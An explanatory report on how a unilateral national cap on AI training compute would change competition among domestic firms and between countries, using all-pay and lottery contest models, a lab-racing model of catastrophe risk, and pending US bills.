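# Unilateral national compute caps: effects on competition between firms and between states

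## What is a unilateral national compute cap, and which two contests does it affect?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power AI developers may use. A unilateral national cap is one that a single country imposes on its own developers while developers elsewhere remain uncapped. The idea comes from the debate over how to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems. A country that slows its own firms also changes who is likely to win two contests, one among those firms and the other between itself and rival countries.

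Compute is short for computing power. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers over a vast body of data, and the compute used is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations. A firm's or country's compute is measured by its number of chips, or by the electrical power of the data centres that house them. A good AI chip of recent years manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years for a run of 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand chips would need about a month.

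### Forms of cap

A cap can apply to each training run. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, no developer may use more than that to train a model, but a rich developer may still train twenty models just below the limit and use unlimited compute to run them. That gap matters more than it used to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute to work out an answer.

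A cap per developer covers everything one firm uses over a period, say a year. It closes the gap, but the authorities have to account for every chip the firm owns or rents. A cap on the national total doesn't specify how compute is divided among developers. Suppose a country allows 100 units of compute a year and has two developers. The government could give each of them 50, auction the units, or hand them out in proportion to what each firm had before, and the rivalry between the two firms would be quite different in each case.

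The country must also decide whether the limit applies to every data centre on its soil or to its own firms, wherever they compute. If the US limited compute by location, a US developer could avoid the limit by renting servers in the Gulf, while a Chinese developer renting servers in Virginia would have to obey it. A limit by nationality would cover the US developer in the Gulf but not the Chinese developer in Virginia.

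### Why compute is the quantity to limit

Compute is physical, unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to see. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls compute the main input of a frontier lab and uses the term to cover chips, data centres and electricity. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that US data centres are reaching gigawatt scale and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. An inspector can find a building of that size without access to any code.

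Governments also have some experience controlling who gets advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term. Those developers still trail closely, which Chan attributes to more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented overseas and distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. So a limit on compute slows a developer without determining what it can build, and the same would presumably be true of a limit a country put on its own firms.

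### The two contests

The domestic contest is the competition among firms in the home country, which is the country that imposes the cap. In the American case, the main contestants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for commercial leadership, meaning customers, revenue and the capital these attract.

The interstate contest is the competition between countries for technological leadership, here mainly between the United States and China. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Chan testified in April that the best Chinese models lagged the American frontier by "several months or more". The spending gap was wider. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

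It is less clear what the winner of the interstate contest would get. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence usually means a theoretical AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Chan, by contrast, describes a Chinese government that cares more about cheap models, wide adoption, and AI in factories and robots than about being first to general intelligence. If Chan is right, the United States would lose ground under a cap on frontier training, but in a contest that China is only partly pursuing.

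### Prize, effort and best response

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 to whichever firm leads it. Each spends on compute to improve its chance, and the money is gone whether it wins or loses. Economists call the 100 the "prize" and the spending "effort." If A spends 30 and loses, it is 30 poorer, whereas the loser in an ordinary auction keeps its money.

Contest models differ in how effort determines the winner. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins. If the prize is worth 100 and A spends 40 while B spends 41, B gains 59 and A loses 40. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The same spending then gives A a 49 per cent chance and B a 51 per cent chance, so B's extra unit makes little difference.

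A firm's best response is the effort that gives it the largest average gain, given what the others do. In the lottery contest with a prize V and a rival who spends y, it is √(Vy) − y. With a prize of 100, if B spends 36, A does best to spend 24. This gives A a 40 per cent chance of winning, worth 40 on average, for an average gain of 16. If B spends 64, A does best to spend 16, for an average gain of only 4. When both spend 25, neither can do better by changing, so the contest settles there.

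The all-pay auction has no such resting point. If B spends 40, A's best response is to spend slightly more than 40. B then wants to spend slightly more than A, and so on up to 100, where winning yields no profit and the firm that is behind would rather spend nothing. But if that firm spends nothing, the other has no reason to spend 100. In theory, each firm therefore chooses its spending at random between 0 and 100, averaging 50, so together they spend the full value of the prize on average. In the lottery contest they spend half of it. A firm's reach is the most it could spend without losing money if it won. Here that is 100 for both firms, and a cap of 60 would cut a capped firm's reach to 60.

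The real market for AI probably lies between these two models. Gan represents the rivalry among US labs with a single number for how much arriving early matters. At zero, speed does not affect a lab's chance of winning, and at very high values the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. With the value Gan uses, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Gan did not measure this value, but assumed that labs put half their compute into capability research and chose the value that produces that share in the model.

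### What lawmakers have proposed

As of December 2026, no national government appears to have enacted a cap on compute for frontier training or adopted one as policy. Members of the US Congress have formally proposed something close to one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. While it lasted, this pause would act as a unilateral national cap on each training run. The cap would be low by present standards, since a data centre with 300,000 of the chips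 described earlier could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is a different kind of rule because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but the training pause would begin at home without waiting for these measures. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

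Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and at least one of the bill's original backers wants the new Congress to put a pause at the top of its agenda. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. They put the majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models before release.

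An earlier Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would restrict compute by location, banning the construction or upgrading of AI data centres in the United States from the day of enactment until Congress had passed laws on product safety, workers and local consent. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling. It would cap the growth of national compute but leave existing sites running, so it would preserve the differences among US firms more than narrow them. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which makes it less unilateral than a moratorium alone.

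Local pauses on data centres are more common. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters worried mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures don't set a national ceiling on compute, since a developer that loses one site can look for another.

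Other proposals limit something other than compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk of each company's work and the government caps that risk. A company with a convincing safety case could then use any amount of compute. In the group's worked example, which Gan uses as a scenario, the regime lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent, though both numbers are judgments.

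Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. It includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a full pause. His outline would limit the pace of development, and a firm could use the waiting time to buy more chips. Two other proposals set no ceiling on training. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would let the federal government block dangerous releases, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman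 Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

Compute thresholds and compute caps are both expressed as a number of operations, but a threshold can trigger legal duties without limiting training. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses 10²⁶ operations to define which systems fall under a federal testing programme. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵, the same figure as the Sanders–Casar bill, but a developer that crosses it in Europe may continue training, with extra evaluation and reporting duties. Milder laws like these are the ones that pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed and those close to existing industry practice had become law.

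The White House Accord on Super Intelligence limits even less. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Gan points out that it does not address how fast labs develop their models, and concludes that each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

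### One rule, two effects

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each company can voluntarily slow its own work but none can slow the others, and that the same is true of countries. A national law addresses this problem among domestic companies by binding them all at once, but it does not bind other countries. The findings in Sanders's moratorium bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei has argued that the need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

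Suppose US firm A can afford 100 units of compute, US firm B can afford 60 and Chinese firm C can afford 40. Suppose also that each pairing is a lottery contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's compute. Without a cap, A has a 62 per cent chance of beating B and a 71 per cent chance of beating C. If the United States then caps every domestic developer at 50 units, A and B each have a 50 per cent chance against the other, because the cap binds both. C is not capped, so A's chance against it falls to 56 per cent, and to 40 per cent if C later finds the money for 75 units. This example holds everyone else's spending fixed, which real rivals would not do, but it already shows the puzzle that a cap which evens the contest between domestic firms also worsens their odds against foreign ones.

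## How does the cap change competition among the firms it binds?

A common cap narrows the gap between unequal firms because the stronger firm can no longer outspend the weaker one by much. Their total spending may still rise if the highest spender is sure to win and the cap is only moderately tight.

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that when lobbyists compete for a favour from a politician, a cap on what each can spend can raise their total spending. Che and Gale noted that the same could apply to research, where a limit on each firm's R&D spending might raise the total and bring the innovation sooner.

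### Two unequal firms without a cap

Suppose firms A and B compete in an all-pay auction for a market worth 10 to A and 6 to B, perhaps because A already has more customers. Both firms know these values and choose their spending at the same time. A fair coin settles a tie.

B's reach is 6, so A could win for certain by spending slightly more than that, for a gain of 4. But as with two equal firms, no fixed amount is stable. Both firms randomise, each in a way that leaves the other with no single best amount to spend.

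Let F_A(b) be the chance that A spends b or less. If B spends b, its average gain is 6 × F_A(b) − b. B can get zero by staying out, and in equilibrium it gets no more than that, so F_A(b) = b/6. This means A is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 6, and spends 3 on average.

A's average gain must be 4 at every amount it might spend, so 10 × F_B(b) − b = 4, which gives F_B(b) = 0.4 + b/10. Setting b to zero shows that B stays out 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, its spending is spread evenly between 0 and 6, so its overall average is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

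Total effort is therefore 4.8. B wins only if it enters, and then it has an even chance, so it wins 30 per cent of the time and A wins 70 per cent. In general, if the prize is worth v to the stronger firm and w to the weaker one, the stronger firm wins with probability 1 − w/2v and total effort is w(v + w)/2v. Two firms that both valued the market at 6 would spend 6 between them. Total effort is lower here because B's weaker position discourages it, and A can spend less because B often stays out.

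### The same firms under a common cap

A cap above 6 changes nothing, since neither firm would spend that much. A cap of 4 changes how the firms spread their spending, but A still averages 3, B still averages 1.8, and A still wins 70 per cent of the time. A spends 4 two-thirds of the time and between 0 and 2 otherwise. B spends nothing 40 per cent of the time, 4 another 40 per cent, and between 0 and 2 the remaining 20 per cent. Neither firm spends between 2 and 4, because spending up to the cap at least secures a tie. The averages and A's chance of winning are the same for any cap between 3 and 6, except that at exactly 5 a second equilibrium also exists.

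The outcome changes abruptly when the cap falls below 3, which is half of the weaker firm's prize. With a cap of 2.9, B can match A's maximum and get an even chance of a prize worth 6. That chance is worth 3, so B gains 0.1 on average. A can't answer by spending more, so B has no reason to stay out, and A would lose if it spent less. Both firms therefore always spend 2.9, for a total of 5.8, and each wins half the time.

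From there on, total effort is twice the cap. Any cap between 2.4 and 3 therefore raises total effort above its uncapped level of 4.8, and only a cap below 2.4 reduces it.

| Cap | A's chance of winning | Total effort | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 50% | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 | 50% | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
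| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

B gains from every cap below 3. A loses unless the cap is below 1, where the money it saves outweighs its worse odds. Together, the two firms are better off with a cap below 2. The table doesn't show the loss that occurs because A wins less often and the market goes more often to B, which can do less with it. The average value of the prize to its winner drops from 8.8 to 8. Che and Gale add that this is a loss to society only if the firms' valuations match the public's.

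In this model, a cap of 2.9 would be a bad choice for a government that wants to slow AI development, because the firms would use a fifth more compute than they did before the law.

A cap can also draw in firms that would otherwise spend nothing. Without a cap, only the two firms that value the market most spend anything. Suppose a third firm values the market at 5.4. Under a cap of 1.7, matching the other two gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 1.8, so all three firms spend the cap, for a total of 5.1. With only the first two firms, the same cap would have cut the total to 3.4.

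### Does total spending really rise?

Much of the later literature asks how far this result depends on the set-up, and the rise in spending turns out to be fragile.

A cap can raise total spending only if the highest spender is certain to win. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, studied contests in which a higher bid improves the odds but doesn't guarantee a win, and found that total bids are highest with no cap. In a lottery contest where winning is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, for example, A spends 2.34 and B spends 1.41 without a cap, and A wins 62.5 per cent of the time. A cap of 2 holds A to 2, but B's best response rises only to 1.46, because an extra unit of spending improves B's chance only slightly. The cap still makes the contest more even, cutting A's chance to 58 per cent, but total spending falls from 3.75 to 3.46.

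The effect of a cap also depends on how ties are broken. If two AI firms both train at the legal limit, customers will choose between their products, so the outcome won't be random, and the firm with better algorithms or better sales staff will have the edge. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, showed that different tie-breaking rules lead to different equilibria. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2016), in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, describe that work as showing that the cap no longer raises spending if the stronger firm wins every tie. The weaker firm then gains nothing by matching its rival. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) studies a related case in which the politician prefers one lobbyist's position. The cap then helps the preferred side, and once it binds, tightening it always lowers expected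 spending.

Another assumption is that each firm knows what the prize is worth to the other. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, instead assumed that each contestant knows only what the prize is worth to itself. They found that no cap raises the average bid if costs rise in proportion to the bid or more slowly, however many contestants there are. If costs rise faster than the bid, a cap can raise the average bid when there are enough contestants, and if costs rise steeply enough, it can do so with any number of contestants.

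For contests with very many participants, *Bid caps in large contests* reports that rigid caps always lower total costs but can, under some conditions, raise total bids when costs are convex, meaning that they rise faster than the bid. Convex costs are plausible in AI. If firms compete on how capable their models are, and each gain in capability takes more compute than the one before, then capability is the bid and compute is the cost. In that case, a cap could raise the average capability of the firms' models while lowering the compute they use.

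*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016), an earlier version of that work, explains why the results differ so much. With two unequal firms, each faces a different opponent, and a tiny cut in the cap can bring the weaker firm in all at once, as in the jump at 3 in the example. With many contestants, or a few who look alike to one another beforehand, each faces almost the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect. The American frontier has about five main firms with visibly different resources, so in this respect it is closer to Che and Gale's case than to the large contest.

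Lawmakers, however, may have to set the cap before they know which firm will be ahead or by how much. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that when a cap is set without this knowledge, lowering it always reduces expected total spending, though it may raise spending in a particular case.

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. They had 240 people bid in pairs over 40 rounds for a prize worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other. Theory predicts that bids will total 40 without an effective cap and 58 with a cap of 29, just under half of the weaker player's prize. Under that cap, the weaker players bid over 70 per cent more, but the total did not rise. A looser cap of 53 could raise the total by almost 30 per cent, and the total rose even when ties were broken evenly, where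 theory predicts no change. The participants therefore did compete harder in a more even contest, but not at the cap where theory predicts they would. They were students, and boards of directors may bid differently.

### Caps that firms can exceed at a price

Che and Gale's cap is absolute, unlike many real caps. American baseball teams, for instance, may exceed the salary limit if they pay a "luxury tax" on the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein's 2006 comment, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, assumes that contestants can exceed the cap by paying a fine, risking punishment or spending less efficiently, and that both contestants face the same costs. Under these assumptions, the cap lowers bids but doesn't change expected total spending or either contestant's chance of winning.

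Suppose that in the example the cap is 3 and a surcharge doubles the cost of each unit of compute above it. B's highest sensible bid falls from 6 units of compute to 4.5, since 4.5 units now cost 6. Each firm still spends what it did before, and the firm that spends more still gets more compute, so A still wins 70 per cent of the time. Of the 4.8 they together spend on average, 4.2 buys compute and 0.6 goes on the surcharge. A government that cares about the amount of compute would get a modest reduction, but the contest would be no more even.

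Che and Gale replied in the same year and under the same title. They agreed about fines and showed that the result holds even if one side has lower bidding costs. But they found two cases in which a soft cap still raises the total cost when the stronger side has lower costs. In the first, the penalty is something other than money, such as prison. It burdens both sides equally, which reduces the stronger side's advantage. In the second, contestants can substitute another kind of effort for money. If the stronger side depends more on money, a cap on money can bind that side alone, which gives the weaker side more reason to compete.

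A limit on each training run leaves firms free to compete through better algorithms, better data and more compute after training. If all firms are equally good at these, Kaplan and Wettstein's result suggests that each firm's odds of winning stay the same and firms spend the money elsewhere. If the richest firm leads mainly because of its larger training runs, the limit hurts it most, as in Che and Gale's reply, and the contest becomes closer and more costly. A limit on each developer's total compute is closer to the absolute cap in the original model, if the authorities can enforce it.

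### Why firms might want a rule that binds them all

Firms of equal strength have reason to welcome a cap because it reduces what they spend competing with each other. The two firms in the earlier all-pay example spent their whole prize of 100 between them. With an absolute cap of 30, they would spend 60 and gain 20 each.

The firms can't achieve this by promising to limit their spending, because if A keeps to 30 and B spends 31, B wins for certain and gains 69. The cap has to bind both firms, and each has to believe that it binds the other. An agreement among the firms could also raise antitrust problems, and Gan notes the same concern about the White House Accord.

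A second reason may apply in AI if faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every firm. Gan's model includes both this shared risk and competition for the market.

The model has three identical labs. Each chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with the capability of the labs' AIs and the pace of improvement, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize that makes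 up half of the industry's value at that point, and each lab keeps the rest of its business.

How fast the labs go depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, written V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. A lab that arrives a month earlier adds V/N to the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs. In return it gets its reward sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It also takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the condition at which racing labs settle:

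V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, no lab can gain on another and the labs count the whole hazard, so the condition is V = r, or 0.25 per cent a month. Racing labs will therefore refuse a delay unless it removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require.

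### One lab's restraint against a common rule

In Gan's baseline, racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The best common rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 per cent of compute. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent.

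If one lab adopts that rule alone, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. The pattern is the same under milder restraint.

| Research share under restraint | Rivals' share if one lab restrains itself | Catastrophe probability, one lab | Catastrophe probability, all labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

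In each row, one lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. One lab is a third of this industry, so the shortfall arises mainly because rivals carry on much as before, and less because they undo its work. The drop to 6 per cent also depends on a very long delay. If the rule may delay completion by at most 12 months, the best rule allows 7.7 per cent research and leaves a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe.

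These figures are illustrative inputs and results calculated from them. Gan states that they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. The 75 per cent figure and the 50 per cent research share are both assumptions. The model can show how much difference a common rule would make if the danger were that large, but it provides no evidence that the danger is that large.

Gan also reruns the model with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8 per cent, and the racing labs' threshold is about seven times the common rule's instead of 33 times. The contest explains 44 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 per cent in the baseline, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the contest and the uncounted hazard. The calibration fails below a probability of about 12 per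 cent, because the labs would exceed 50 per cent research even with no prize for speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that doesn't. Readers who accept the survey figures have little reason to rely on Gan's split between the contest and the uncounted hazard.

When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Their odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But as long as a lab's chance of winning is below one half, a further month's lead also adds more to that chance than it did before, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes from an equal start, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a lab's other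 business, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five. The baseline ratio is exactly 3, so with three labs a small restraint draws no response, although the large restraints in the table do make rivals slow down. With five labs, which is roughly the American situation, restraint by one would speed up the others unless the prize were worth more than 15 times their other business.

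### How many firms the cap binds

More labs also make each lab race harder. The threshold in Gan's model is 5.0 per cent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Research rises from 11 per cent of compute to 50 and then to 95, the most that the safety share allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

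A cap low enough to bring a weaker firm back into the contest adds a rival, which increases the pressure on each firm to go faster, and so to break the cap. A firm that secretly did so would gain on every firm that complied, so the cap needs monitoring for as long as there is a prize for winning.

Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that goes to research, while the labs' total compute keeps doubling every six months. A compute cap in fixed units would instead become tighter relative to what firms could afford as chips got cheaper and revenues grew. Under Che and Gale's assumptions, a cap that started too high to change anything could therefore raise total effort as it tightened, before eventually reducing it. The government could avoid this by setting the initial cap below the range where total effort rises.

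## What does the cap do to the country's chances against an uncapped rival?

A cap that applies only to the leading country does not reduce its chances against a rival as long as the cap is above the most the rival could or would spend. If the competition is modeled as an all-pay auction, a cap slightly below that level eliminates the country's entire advantage.

### Reach with and without a cap

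Suppose the two contestants are now countries, each acting as a single unit. This leaves out competition among firms within each country. Leadership is worth 10 to the home country and 6 to the foreign rival.

A cap's effect is easiest to see through each side's reach, the most it would or could spend for a certain win. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008, published in final form in 2009) shows that when there is one prize, the second-highest reach, which Siegel calls the threshold, determines what everyone gains on average. Here the reaches are 10 and 6, so the threshold is 6. As in the domestic contest with the same prizes, the home country, the stronger side, gains 4 on average and the rival gains zero. The home country can't gain more than 4, because it must sometimes spend close to 6. If it never did, the rival could spend less than 6, win for certain and still gain.

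Siegel's model lets contestants spend without limit. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, extended the result to contestants with spending limits. A cap of 5 cuts the home country's reach from 10 to 5, so the rival now has the higher reach, at 6. The home country would still be willing to spend 6 for a prize worth 10, but the cap forbids it. The threshold is now 5, so the rival gains 6 − 5 = 1 and the home country gains zero.

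### The odds under a one-sided cap

Let the prize be worth v₁ to the home country and v₂ to the rival, and let the home cap m be lower than both values. Let F_H(b) be the chance that the home country spends b or less, and F_F(b) the same for the rival.

The rival must gain v₂ − m at every amount it might spend:

v₂ × F_H(b) − b = v₂ − m, so F_H(b) = 1 − m/v₂ + b/v₂

Setting b to zero gives the probability that the home country stays out, 1 − m/v₂. If it enters, its spending is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and m.

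The home country must gain zero at every amount:

v₁ × F_F(b) − b = 0, so F_F(b) = b/v₁ for b below m

This accounts for only m/v₁ of the rival's probability. The rest of the time, the rival spends m, which the home country can't exceed.

If the home country spends b, it wins with probability b/v₁. Averaging over the amounts it might spend gives its overall chance of winning:

m² / (2v₁v₂)

Liu, Qin and Wang (2025), in *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*, derive the same two distributions for any two bidders with unequal budgets.

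The derivation assumes that the rival wins a tie at the cap, which represents its freedom to spend slightly more than m. Pastine and Pastine show why this assumption is needed, using an example in which the prize is worth 2 to both sides and one side can spend at most 1. If a coin toss settled ties, the limited side could spend exactly 1 and win three-quarters of the time. The other side would then want to spend the smallest possible amount above 1, but no such amount exists, so the contest would have no equilibrium.

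With prizes of 10 and 6, the results are as follows.

| Cap on home country | Home country's chance of winning | Home effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Home country's average gain | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 5.9 | 29% | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 21% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0 | 3 |
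| 2 | 3.3% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0 | 4 |

A cap of 5 on both countries would have left the home country with a 70 per cent chance, the same as the stronger firm had under the cap in the domestic contest.

### Why the loss comes all at once

A cap of 6.1 has no effect, but a cap of 5.9 cuts the home country's chance of winning from 70 to 29 per cent. The home country's average spending falls only from 3 to 2.9, so nearly all of the change comes from the rival. The rival stays out 40 per cent of the time when there is no cap, because the home country can always outspend it. Under a cap of 5.9, it never stays out, and 41 per cent of the time it spends the full 5.9.

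The two countries' total effort is m + (m²/2)(1/v₂ − 1/v₁). In the example, any cap between about 4.2 and 6 raises the total above its uncapped level of 4.8. *Allocation games with caps* also finds that unequal caps in all-pay auctions may raise total spending considerably. If a government adopted a cap of 5 to slow AI development, its country would lose most of its chance of leading, and the two countries would use a fifth more compute than before. A cap below about 4.2 reduces the total, but the home country then wins less than 15 per cent of the time.

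Loosening the cap from 3 to 5 raises the home country's chance of winning from 7.5 to 21 per cent. Spending also rises, and the country's average gain stays at zero. A government that cares about leadership for its own sake would value the better chance of winning, even though its firms would make no more money.

The sudden loss affects only a country that is ahead. A country that is behind has no advantage to lose, so its odds worsen gradually as the cap tightens. Suppose the prize is worth 6 to the home country and 10 to the rival. Without a cap, the home country wins 30 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average. A cap of 5.9 lowers its chance of winning to 29 per cent and a cap of 5 lowers it to 21 per cent. Total effort also falls.

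### When the cap does no harm abroad

The rival's reach is the most compute it is both willing and able to use. If export controls, for example, limit the rival to 4 units, its reach is 4, even though the prize is worth 6 to it. With no cap at home, the home country wins 87 per cent of the time and gains 6. A home cap of 5 changes neither number, but a cap of 3.9 cuts the home country's chance of winning to 13 per cent, an even steeper fall than before.

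*All-pay auctions with asymmetric effort constraints* proves a similar result for any number of contestants when bids come in discrete steps. If one contestant has a higher spending limit than all the others, only that contestant has a positive average gain, however much the others value the prize.

How much a rival is willing to spend depends on what it wants. If Chan is right about Beijing's priorities, China would spend less on frontier training than its wealth suggests. The United States could then adopt a lower cap without hurting its chances against China.

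Reach is hard to observe, however, and actual spending is a poor guide to it. Without a cap, the rival in the example spends only 1.8 on average because it usually expects to lose, though it would spend up to 6 for a certain win. If the home government set a seemingly generous cap of twice the rival's average spending, its own chance of winning would fall to 11 per cent. So the present spending gap between American and Chinese companies doesn't show how low an American cap could safely go. If Chinese companies could get the chips, they might spend much more once American companies could no longer outspend them.

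A government that doesn't know the rival's reach can only judge how likely a given cap is to fall below it. Suppose the prize is worth between 4 and 8 to the rival, with every value equally likely. The contestants know the value, but the government doesn't. Without a cap, the home country gains 4 on average. A cap of 7 lowers this to 3.4, and a cap of 5 lowers it to 1.4. The expected loss grows steadily as the cap tightens, even though in any single case the home country either keeps its whole advantage or loses all of it.

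The amount of compute the rival can obtain can also change. Suppose the home cap is 5 and the rival can obtain only 4 units. If the rival expands its supply to just over 5, its average gain rises from 0 to 1, while the home country's falls from 6 to 0. Pastine and Pastine point out that when contestants can first invest in raising their limits, that stage is like an all-pay contest too. Each wants to invest just enough to overtake the other, or not to invest at all. If the home cap is just above the rival's present limit, the rival therefore knows that a small expansion would be enough to overtake the home country.

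### How much depends on the assumptions

The loss is this sudden largely because the model assumes that the highest spender always wins. In the earlier lottery example, a cap of 2 held back only the stronger side and lowered its chance of winning from 62.5 to 58 per cent. Here the same cap lowers it from 70 to 3.3 per cent. If the AI market lies between the two models, the capped country's chance would be more likely to fall steeply around the most its rival would be willing to spend than to drop all at once.

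Even when chance plays a part, a small change in what contestants may spend can have a large effect if they must spend either nothing or at least some minimum. Klunover and Morgan (2019), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, give an example with two equal contestants and a prize of 100. Neither spends anything if the minimum is 51, but both spend 49 if the minimum is 49. A frontier data centre also has a minimum useful size, and a cap just below it would shut the home country out altogether.

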